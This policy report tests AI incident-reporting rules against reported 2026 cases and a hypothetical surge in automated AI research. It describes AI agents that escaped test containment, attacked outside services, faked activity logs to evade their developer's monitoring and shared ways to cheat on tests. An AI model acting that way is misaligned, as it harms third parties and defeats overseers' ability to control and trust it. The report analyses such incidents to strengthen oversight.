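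A European Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had also notified the Commission, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Commission officials later said OpenAI had informed them before the incident became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If they were referring to OpenAI's own announcement of the incident, OpenAI informed the Commission within about a day of identifying its agents.

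It is less clear whom OpenAI told in the United States. A spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had contacted federal authorities.

### RubyGems, the Australian portal and Anthropic's tests

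RubyGems is a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* reports that in May OpenAI's agents flooded it with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. The registry's operator, Ruby Central, closed sign-ups for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*.

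Independent security researchers publicly linked the packages to OpenAI in September. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson said in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not sent the AI Office a formal incident report, but that the office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. In the statements Euractiv reports, OpenAI does not say when it first connected the packages to its agents, so no reporting deadline can be calculated.

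In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. LawAI briefly describes this as a breach of a government health portal and notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office. How the laws apply depends heavily on whether the agents reached patients' records.

Anthropic disclosed three breaches on 30 July. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs after the attack on Hugging Face and found that its Claude models had accessed other organisations' live systems. Because the review followed the attack, Anthropic probably learned of the breaches in the second half of July. The models were supposed to be confined to test environments, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The Commission officials said that Anthropic,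 like OpenAI, had informed them before going public.

### Results under each law

The table applies the RAISE Act as if it had been in force, along with a hypothetical general duty to an AI regulator on the same terms as Principle 11.

| Incident | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | General duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | **Uncertain.** None of the four listed harms clearly occurred, but the Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches | **Probably not.** Nobody was hurt, and it is debatable whether the agents' deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk | **Probably not.** Sol's public release probably provides the link to New York, but the incident definition matches California's | **Yes.** The agents defeated OpenAI's controls and attacked another company |
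| RubyGems | **Uncertain.** OpenAI disputes that its agents tried to exploit security flaws, and the models may not have been on the market | **Probably not.** There is no known injury or deception of OpenAI | **Probably not.** A four-day suspension of registrations is not a listed harm, and the models' link to New York is unclear | **Very likely.** The agents disrupted a service that other developers rely on |
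| Australian portal | **Uncertain.** Access to patients' records could make the breach serious, but EU rights law may not protect those records | **Probably not.** Access to records is not a bodily injury, and there is no known loss near $1 billion | **Probably not.** A privacy breach alone fits none of the four categories | **Yes.** A regulator would expect to hear that agents had entered a government health system |
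| Anthropic's tests | **Uncertain.** Three intrusions could be serious breaches, but the exemption for testing may apply | **Probably not.** There is no known injury, and a configuration error explains the internet access without any deception | **Probably not.** Faster reporting would not help, because no listed category clearly applies | **Yes.** The same kind of control failed at three organisations' expense |

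### Whether the EU AI Act required a report

The Hugging Face attack does not fit the Act's definition of a serious incident well. It killed or injured nobody. LawAI adds that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law and that there is no public evidence of a relevant infringement of fundamental rights. The only remaining ground is harm to property, which the attack caused only if "property" includes data or source code.

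OpenAI's duty to report therefore depended mainly on the Commission's non-binding view that serious cybersecurity breaches are reportable, and on whether that view extends to attacks by a model. OpenAI had also signed the Code of Practice, which commits it to reporting such breaches.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied to the test. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official believes the Act can apply if the escape affects the EU market.

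LawAI argues that the Hugging Face incident could fall within the Act because some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two days earlier. OpenAI would then have to describe the unreleased model too, since a report that left out the main model in the attack would be of little use. This argument is persuasive, but it depends on when Sol was released. If OpenAI had released Sol a week later, neither model would have been on the market during the attack. LawAI notes that some lawyers would still apply the Act, because they think a model intended for the market must comply from the start of its development.

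OpenAI may have reported the Hugging Face incident out of caution, not because it accepted any of these arguments. Euractiv suggests that the company reads the duty fairly narrowly, since it reported its most serious known incident but not RubyGems. That is plausible, although OpenAI may instead have believed that the RubyGems activity was harmless, as it said. The Commission would have good reason to question that description, because Ruby Central had to stop registrations and remove hundreds of files.

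It is unclear whether OpenAI reported another episode, in which its agents used a German programming wiki as a message board to share ways of cheating on tests. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported it. The two accounts may differ on whether informal contact counts as a report.

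In October the AI Office asked both companies for detailed information about the incidents, having found their voluntary disclosures inadequate. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, lists security, external evaluations and monitoring among the subjects of the request. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) calls this an investigation, but the Commission had not found any breach of the Act at that stage.

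### Whether California and New York would have required one

SB 53's three harm-based categories do not cover the Hugging Face attack, which caused no injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) therefore concentrates on the deception category, and finds it uncertain whether the attack meets each part of the test.

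The first part is deception of the developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every available means to solve the task. In late August, two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding makes it much easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to avoid its monitoring.

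SB 53's evaluation exemption probably does not help OpenAI. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability and, as far as they know, did not plan for an attack on a real company. KQED, however, states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The hardest question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt it, because the attack fell far short of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential danger a little. However, SB 53 expressly includes autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe. About 700 agents had done both, and OpenAI described their abilities in its technical report as a "critical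 shift in the security landscape". A prosecutor might struggle to show that the law required a report, although a cautious compliance officer would have filed one.

California's officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR had not yet published its findings on the falsified logs. Cal OES has told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it does not explain why this incident falls outside the deception category.

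LawAI notes that public data do not show whether the research model behind most of the attack took more than 10^26 operations to train. If it took fewer, OpenAI could argue that it was not a frontier model and that only Sol's smaller part in the attack counts. The same question arises for the models in Anthropic's tests.

The result under New York's RAISE Act would be much the same as in California, because both laws use the same definition. The RAISE Act would also require some connection between the model and New York. A widely available model such as Sol would probably have one, but a research model that OpenAI used only in California might not.

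The public record does not show whether OpenAI sent Cal OES anything. Snow's statement implies that no incident report was due, but a company can file one voluntarily, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI said it would review the incident under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. If that review produced an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, OpenAI had to send Cal OES a quarterly summary, even though the incident itself was probably not reportable.

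### The deadlines for Hugging Face

Suppose each law did require a report, and the deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers.

| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, if it had been in force | 72 hours | 23 July | OpenAI had informed the Commission and published a first account |
| EU Code of Practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July | The Commission had confirmed receiving OpenAI's notification |
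| SB 53 | 15 days | 4 August | OpenAI had published two updates, but had not yet finished its technical report |

OpenAI therefore met the Code's deadline if the notification contained what the Code requires. Nolan gives the EU deadlines as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents, but those match the Code's deadlines for other kinds of harm.

Whether Anthropic met the Code's five-day deadline depends on when it found its first breach, and that date is not public. If it found the breach on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement, the deadline would have been 27 July. The officials said Anthropic told them before it went public on 30 July, but that does not show whether it told them by 27 July.

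### What a general duty would have added

OpenAI would have had to tell a regulator about the Hugging Face attack by 20 July under a general duty, but the more interesting question is whether it would have had to report something earlier. Its technical report describes several warnings:

- On 26 May agents gained internet access that they were not supposed to have. Around that time an internal team saw such access and noticed agents leaving messages for one another.
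- On 27 June security staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took that service offline and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

A British bank that found a similar failure in its controls on 5 July would very likely have had to tell its regulator, even if the failure had harmed no one. A similar duty would have required OpenAI to give notice six days before the agents first broke into Hugging Face. A regulator could then have asked why the evaluations were restarting so soon and whether the agents could still reach the internet.

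No listed trigger would have required a report before the attack. The Code's deadline could not start until there was a serious breach, and the state laws would have required harm, or deception that demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk. Every date in the table of deadlines falls after the attack, so the table makes the lists look more useful than they were.

A general duty to inform might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July, so they might not have reported the most worrying facts. A regulator might also have done nothing in six days. Still, OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

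The earliest signals are harder to classify. On 8 May a single agent tried and failed to get internet access to finish an impossible task. Arnold and Llerena report that METR has found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a regulator that wanted to hear about every such attempt would receive many notices. The RubyGems activity a few days later differed because it affected an outside service. If OpenAI knew about it then, and about the Australian portal in June, a regulator could have seen a pattern well before July.

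### What the companies volunteered

The only statutory incident report that OpenAI may have owed for the Hugging Face incident was to the AI Office, and that depended on the Commission's reading of the Act. The reporting laws did not require OpenAI's public announcement, its technical report or the investigation by METR and Redwood. Anthropic likewise chose to search its old test runs and publish what it found.

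OpenAI's disclosures were valuable. Its technical report contains far more than SB 53 would have required, including the warnings that make the company look bad. OpenAI also notified Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and notified the owners of other services whose accounts the agents had used.

But the companies controlled what they disclosed. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the first signs dated from May, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had led a request by dozens of members of Congress, and in a statement his office criticised OpenAI for not releasing its logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). In a separate letter, his office was still asking Anthropic for its rules on when to report incidents to victims and the government.

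OpenAI did not disclose the RubyGems and German wiki incidents until others had exposed them. In September it argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing incidents in which models behave in unintended ways, and then published its own framework. The framework may help, but it is voluntary and OpenAI can change it. Governor Newsom has ordered California officials to propose a wider, mandatory disclosure duty that would cover incidents like these, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

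### What these incidents cannot show

All four incidents affected systems outside the companies, so outsiders could notice them. Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it to the police before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. Ruby Central found the malicious packages, and independent researchers later traced them. If a model behaves dangerously without leaving its developer's own computers, there is no outside victim to detect or report it.

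This also makes OpenAI's prompt notice to the Commission very weak evidence of whether it would report an event that only its own staff knew about. By 20 July Hugging Face had published its account and was comparing evidence with OpenAI, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret. The RubyGems incident is slightly better evidence, and OpenAI sent no formal report in that case.

An outside victim also makes the legal question easier. Lawyers can at least argue that an attack on another company is a serious cybersecurity breach, but they would have much more trouble applying that phrase to an unexpected jump in a model's abilities, since nobody has broken into anything.

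These incidents are known only because a company chose to disclose them or an outsider uncovered them, so they don't show how often such incidents happen. As KQED points out, the silence of other AI developers does not mean that their models have never escaped.

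## A sudden gain from automated AI research tested against each law

If a developer's own AI systems suddenly sped up its research, people outside the company might not notice for months, unlike with the AI agent incidents of 2026. None of the three AI laws lists such a gain as a reportable incident. A regulator might learn of it from a periodic risk report, but probably late and in general terms. A general duty to inform would very likely require earlier notice, but it would work only if someone at the company recognised what had happened.

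### What developers have measured

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on automated AI research, but the figures measure different things. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's research and engineering its Claude models do. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index rates tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

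Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. The index measures who does the work, not how fast the company's models improve. If Claude started doing a quarter of the tasks but researchers still spent most of the week waiting for experiments to finish, the index would rise sharply while progress might hardly change.

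On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent produces anything useful. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours.

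How fast a developer's models improve is closer to what a regulator would worry about. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles this pace. Anthropic found no sustained doubling attributable to AI in September, in the system card (a technical and safety document) for Claude Opus 5.5. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

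An outside review soon produced a higher figure. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of it to AI.

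A developer's pace can double without AI causing the whole increase. METR's benchmark figure is 1.9 times the earlier pace, and if AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. The benchmark figure may also overstate the real improvement, because the benchmarks cover tasks whose results are easy to verify and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

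On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met its doubling threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the company's research as a whole. A reporting rule tied to individual models could therefore fail to cover an acceleration that the developer had recognised.

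### How outsiders learned of the acceleration

Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered most of this information. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, explained that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside the companies. In a statement about METR's review, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens within the leading developers.

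Someone who could test only the models on sale would have seen less of the acceleration. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR's benchmark estimate included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had left out the newest models and given a speed-up of 1.7 times.

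Even a published risk report may understate how fast AI development is accelerating. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator with only the public report would have had little basis for asking whether they had.

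### An invented case

The test case is a hypothetical large frontier developer with research staff in San Francisco and New York. It sells an older model in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. On 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect, its researchers begin using a new model from a separate pre-training run of more than 10^26 operations. The developer has no plans to release this model, and nobody in the EU uses it.

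On day 0 the new model leads 5% of the company's research, measured by the same method as Anthropic's index. By day 90 it leads 40%, and the company has made a year's usual gain in training efficiency in one quarter. Nobody is hurt, nothing leaks and the model deceives no one. On 17 March the safety team completes an assessment of catastrophic risk from the model's internal use and concludes that the risk is low.

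*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months, which is a little more than a sixfold gain in a year. If a developer made that year's gain between January and April, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January would take about 1.6 × 10^25 by April. The developer would be improving its methods at four times its normal pace, a much larger change than the rough doubling METR found at Anthropic.

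The table assumes that the developer sends its California summaries on the last day of each quarter and that it updated its older model's EU report on 1 December. The general duty is again hypothetical, with the same terms as Principle 11.

| Day | What has happened | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | General duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1 January) | The new model leads 5% of research | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing, unless the developer already expects a large gain |
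| 30 (31 January) | It leads 15%, and experiments are finishing sooner | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Arguable, so an early conversation would be prudent |
| 90 (1 April) | It leads 40%, and the year's efficiency gain is complete | No incident report under Article 55(1)(c), but possibly an updated framework under Measure 1.4 of the Code | A summary of the March assessment, sent on 31 March under Section 22757.12(d) | A summary of the same assessment, due by 30 April under the quarterly-summary clause | Notice of the gain, if the developer has not already given it |
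| 180 (30 June) | Research continues at the faster pace | Possibly an update to the older model's report, due on 1 June under Measures 7.6 and 7.7 | A second summary, if the developer has made another assessment | The same, due by 30 July | An update, if the earlier notice is no longer accurate |

### Days 0 and 30

The AI laws require no report in the first month. There has been no injury, catastrophic harm or deception, so nothing meets the definition of a critical safety incident that California and New York share. None of the four harms in the EU AI Act has occurred either. The state laws do not treat internal use as deployment, so they do not require a transparency report from the developer.

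Under a general duty, whether the developer must tell the regulator depends on what the developer expects. Giving researchers a better tool is routine, and a regulator would not reasonably expect to be told each time. But British firms must also disclose plans. If the developer forecast in December that the model would lead 40% of its research by spring, a regulator could reasonably expect to hear before day 0, while it could still ask how the company intended to supervise the work.

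The decision is harder on day 30, because the model's share has tripled but a month's figures could reflect brief enthusiasm for a new tool. Under the FCA's approach, a compliance officer would consider both how likely the rise is to continue and how serious the result would be. An officer could reasonably call the FCA that afternoon or wait until the end of February.

### Days 90 and 180

The summary that Cal OES receives on 31 March might not mention the gain. Faster research could contribute to any of the dangers in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but it is not itself one of them. The safety team could therefore assess each danger carefully and still have no reason to record that the model now leads 40% of the company's research.

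Even if the full assessment includes the figure, the developer could leave it out of the summary. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer could not write that its research was proceeding at the usual pace. But it could probably write that it had assessed internal use and found the risk low. New York would receive much the same document up to a month later.

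In Europe, Pistillo notes, the Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. But Model Reports are about models on the market, so the company's report on its older model might never mention what a different, unreleased model has done for the company's research.

The framework offers a better chance, because it requires the developer to forecast when its models will reach a higher tier of risk. If the developer made its forecast in December, a year's worth of progress in three months would probably make that forecast badly out of date, which is a good argument that the framework is no longer adequate. But the Code sets no deadline for finishing the reassessment, and the new forecast might give a date without explaining what caused the change.

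A general duty would very likely require notice by day 90, even if no harm had occurred. The regulator could use the information to prepare for a much more capable successor, check whether people can still supervise the research, or ask whether other developers have seen similar gains.

By day 180 the AI Office might have an updated report on the older model, including the developer's plans for improving it. The developer might satisfy a lenient reader by writing "We use internal models to write code and generate training data," which reveals almost nothing about the gain. The developer could also skip the update if the older model had not changed.

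The efficiency gain also creates a problem for California and New York. The developer could now train a model as capable as the January one with about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, far below the states' threshold of 10^26. Neither state would count that model as a frontier model, so the duty to report critical safety incidents would not cover it even if it injured someone. The EU's presumption of systemic risk would still apply, because its threshold is 10^25. The developer may well use the saved compute to train a stronger model instead, but the efficiency gain would still allow more capable models to fall below the states' threshold.

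### If the developer writes no risk assessment

If the safety team is busy with a product launch and never assesses the new model's internal use, the developer has nothing to summarise for Cal OES or DIGIT, and both state columns in the table are empty from day 0 to day 180.

Whether this breaks the law depends on the company's own framework. If the framework promises an assessment whenever a new model starts to lead a significant share of research, failing to do one could bring a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation in either state. If it promises only to review internal use "as appropriate", the Attorney General would have a much weaker case, and her office might not learn about the model at all.

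A worried safety researcher could go to California's Attorney General but might not be protected from retaliation, because the disclosure must concern a specific and substantial danger. Even specific evidence, such as a chart of falling training costs, would point only to a general danger.

A general duty would require the developer to disclose the gain itself, even without the assessment, which is an advantage over the quarterly summaries.

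### If the developer later sells the model in the EU

If the developer instead decides in June to sell the new model and puts it on the EU market on 1 September, it must give the AI Office a Model Report by that date. The report has to cover the model's role in developing other models and any material change in systemic risk, so omitting the gain would be hard to defend.

The AI Office would probably learn what happened, but not until five months after day 90. Such a gap is realistic: according to Pistillo, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and developers can now do far more with an unreleased model than OpenAI could then. By September, the developer in the example might have used the model to build a successor, and the AI Office would face the same wait to learn about that one.

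If the developer had always meant to sell the model in Europe, it should have sent the Commission the computation notice required by Article 52 around the start of pre-training. That was months before day 0, so the notice could not have mentioned the gain. But in the case described here, nobody planned to sell the model until long after it passed the threshold, so it is hard to say when the two-week deadline falls.

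### If the staff do not see the gain as important

The developer may have all the information and still not understand it. Suppose each of its forty research teams reports that its experiments are going a bit better than planned. One team credits the new model, another a faster data pipeline, and a third its new manager. Nobody calculates the model's share of research across the company, so nobody notices when it reaches 40%.

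Experienced people can misjudge this kind of change. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A safety team that watches only for a model that can replace researchers may dismiss one that makes them all twice as productive. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

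Asking the staff may not help much. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that using the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for the company. An officer who relied on such polls might repeatedly report an intelligence revolution that had not happened, while one who ignored them could miss a real change.

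If nobody at the developer thinks the gain matters, the state summaries and EU reports are unlikely to mention it, and the developer would not send a notice on day 90 under a general duty either. The developer could still be at fault, because the test is objective, but the regulator would have to discover the omission first. A fine two years later might make other companies more careful, but the regulator still would not have known in April 2027 that research had quadrupled in speed.

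### Where a general duty also fails

A general duty, like the quarterly summaries, can reward ignorance. A developer cannot disclose a figure it has never calculated, and a duty to disclose does not by itself require anyone to measure how much research AI is doing. A company with an index like Anthropic's would know by day 90 that its model led 40% of the work, while a rival that kept no such records could truthfully report that its researchers seemed to be having a productive quarter.

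Better measurement would not remove the doubt about when to report. Even with 11 weeks of unusual access to Anthropic, METR could only narrow the acceleration to between 1.3 and 3 times. A gain at the bottom of that range might be an ordinary good year, while one at the top could justify an urgent call. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. To punish a late notice, a regulator would have to show that the developer should have reached the right conclusion at a time when experts might have disagreed about it.

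A developer might also notify the regulator without telling it much. A note that "AI tools continue to improve research productivity" could describe almost any leading developer, not just the invented company. To be open and cooperative, the company would have to say more, but it would have commercial reasons to withhold details. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had best informed METR's conclusions, on the ground that it could help other AI developers move faster. McCandlish defended the redactions for the same reason and accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

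The redactions show that the most useful details may be the ones a developer most wants to protect. Anthropic might still give sensitive evidence to a regulator in confidence, since that is less risky than publishing it. But Prudential delayed telling the FSA about a takeover partly because it feared a leak, and a new way to train AI models at a sixth of the cost could be at least as valuable to a competitor as news of the takeover.

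### The case for reporting research indicators

Chan and colleagues published their paper in September 2026. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They conclude from preliminary evidence that automated AI research could cause an "intelligence explosion", in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less, and that governments urgently need to see more of what is happening inside developers.

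They judge that current mandatory frameworks, such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, either do not adequately cover internal AI research or do not specify which indicators developers must report. The invented case largely supports this view. The two state laws cover internal use but do not require developers to report the share of research that AI leads or the pace of efficiency gains. The Code requires more specific information, but mostly about models that a company sells or plans to sell.

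A simple model in the paper shows why the delay matters. Let A stand for the quality of a developer's AI software. If AI does all the research, and the amount of research labour grows in proportion to A, then:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Each improvement makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than β, and more slowly if β is larger.

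The paper sets λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, using averages from earlier research. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. The last four of the nine doublings in that period take a little over three months in total, so software quality would improve sixteenfold in roughly the time between two quarterly summaries.

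This calculation makes generous assumptions about a possible future. It ignores limits on computing power and data, and it applies only after AI has taken over all of the research, which no developer claims to have achieved. The estimates behind it are also very uncertain. They come from three fields of AI research, and for two of those the 90% intervals include values at which progress would slow down. The paper also cites tasks that may resist automation and training runs that can last three months or more. Still, a gain far smaller than sixteenfold would be enough to make a 30-day wait after the end of the quarter too long for a regulator.

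The paper proposes that policymakers consider requiring standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. The indicators are grouped by the question they help answer.

| Question | Examples of what developers would report |
|---|---|
| How likely is an intelligence explosion? | How far computing power, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes hold research back, and how the company divides its research spending between people, experiments and AI labour |
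| Has one begun? | The fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, and the pace of improvements in algorithmic efficiency |
| Can people still oversee the research? | How the company decides to expand internal use, where AI influences high-stakes research decisions, how people supervise it, and any incidents involving internal systems |

The indicators for whether an explosion has begun would have shown the hypothetical gain directly. By day 90, AI's share of the research had risen eightfold and efficiency was improving at four times its usual rate. The developer would have had to report both figures even if its staff considered them unimportant. Neither the current laws nor a general duty could ensure that. The remaining indicators would help officials judge whether the gain was likely to continue and whether anyone was checking the model's work.

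Some of this already has industry support. OpenAI argues that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, its term for AI that helps build ever better AI. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

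Agreeing on what to count is harder. Chan and colleagues say an intelligence explosion is tricky to define precisely and leave the definition to future work. They also find that companies' voluntary reporting is incomplete and uneven. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its research the month before, and OpenAI reported that its researchers had used 3.1 agent-workdays for each of their own workdays. Because the two companies used different measures, readers could not tell from these figures which had automated more of its work.

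## Whether a general duty to inform would work for AI developers

Regular reports on research indicators would reach regulators even if the developer thought the figures unimportant, but somebody has to choose the indicators in advance. A general duty to inform could cover a development that neither legislators nor regulators had thought of. There are serious objections to imposing such a duty on AI developers, and several depend on whether the regulator has staff who know the company.

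### The argument for a general duty

Legislators can list only the incidents they foresee. California's legislators had stolen weights and deceptive models in mind when they passed SB 53. Less than a year later, about 700 AI agents attacked another company during a test, and lawyers are still unsure whether the attack fits any of the law's four categories.

The developer also usually knows first. OpenAI's staff noticed that agents had unauthorised internet access more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. At that point, no regulator could have known what to ask. A sudden gain from automated AI research could stay hidden from outsiders for much longer.

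A general duty also makes it much harder for a company to justify staying silent. Under a list, its lawyers need only show that the event lacks one element the definition requires, such as an injury. Under a general duty, they would have to explain why a regulator would not reasonably expect to hear that the company's agents had broken into someone else's servers.

### Fair notice

A company should be able to work out what the law requires before the state punishes it. An engineer who notices a problem at night cannot tell from the words "anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know" whether to wake the compliance officer.

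The usual reply to concerns about uncertainty is that the regulator can publish examples and a company in doubt can call and ask. British firms are also protected when they follow the regulator's guidance. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty further by basing the duty on what the developer itself considers important.

This reply works well for the most important events, because most of them are obvious, but it works badly for cases like day 30 of the invented example, when a model's share of research had tripled and might fall back the next month. British firms can consult years of guidance on such questions, while an AI regulator would start with none. The objection would therefore be strongest in the first few years, because good guidance is based on past mistakes and there would not yet be any to learn from.

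### Judgement in hindsight

Investigators who read through months of messages after a disaster already know which one mattered. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff advised that a cyber evaluation did not need to stop. That advice looks much worse after the attack on Hugging Face than it probably did at the time.

A fair regulator would judge the company on what it knew or should have realised at the time. The Prudential case is fairly encouraging on this point. The FSA fined the insurer even though its silence had not damaged markets, so the finding did not depend on a bad outcome.

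Regulators choose which cases to investigate, and they are likely to choose those that ended badly or reached the newspapers. They may never investigate a company that ignored a similar warning but got lucky. Automated AI research makes this problem worse, because even METR's researchers could give only a wide range for how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Regulators could answer most of this objection by punishing developers only when no reasonable developer could have defended staying silent, but they would then have to let some doubtful cases go.

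### Reporting everything to be safe

Under a general duty to inform, a cautious lawyer would tell the company to report everything, since omitting a required notice could cost millions and sending an unnecessary one takes only an hour. A nervous developer might send a notice every time a model tried to cheat on a test.

If companies report too much, regulators can correct this fairly easily by telling them what not to report, as the FCA does when it attaches numerical thresholds to its examples. Companies also have their own reasons to hold back, since any notice can prompt questions and may reveal something about an unreleased model. The evidence from 2026 suggests too little reporting rather than too much, as OpenAI sent the AI Office no formal report about RubyGems.

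The more worrying possibility is that a company buries a serious event among 300 trivial ones, which would technically comply with the duty. A regulator could object that this was not open or cooperative, but only if someone had noticed the serious report.

### An agency too small to read the reports

If six developers each sent 20 notices a week, the government would receive 6,240 a year. At two hours to read and sort each one, that would take 12,480 hours, or about seven full-time staff, which any government could pay for.

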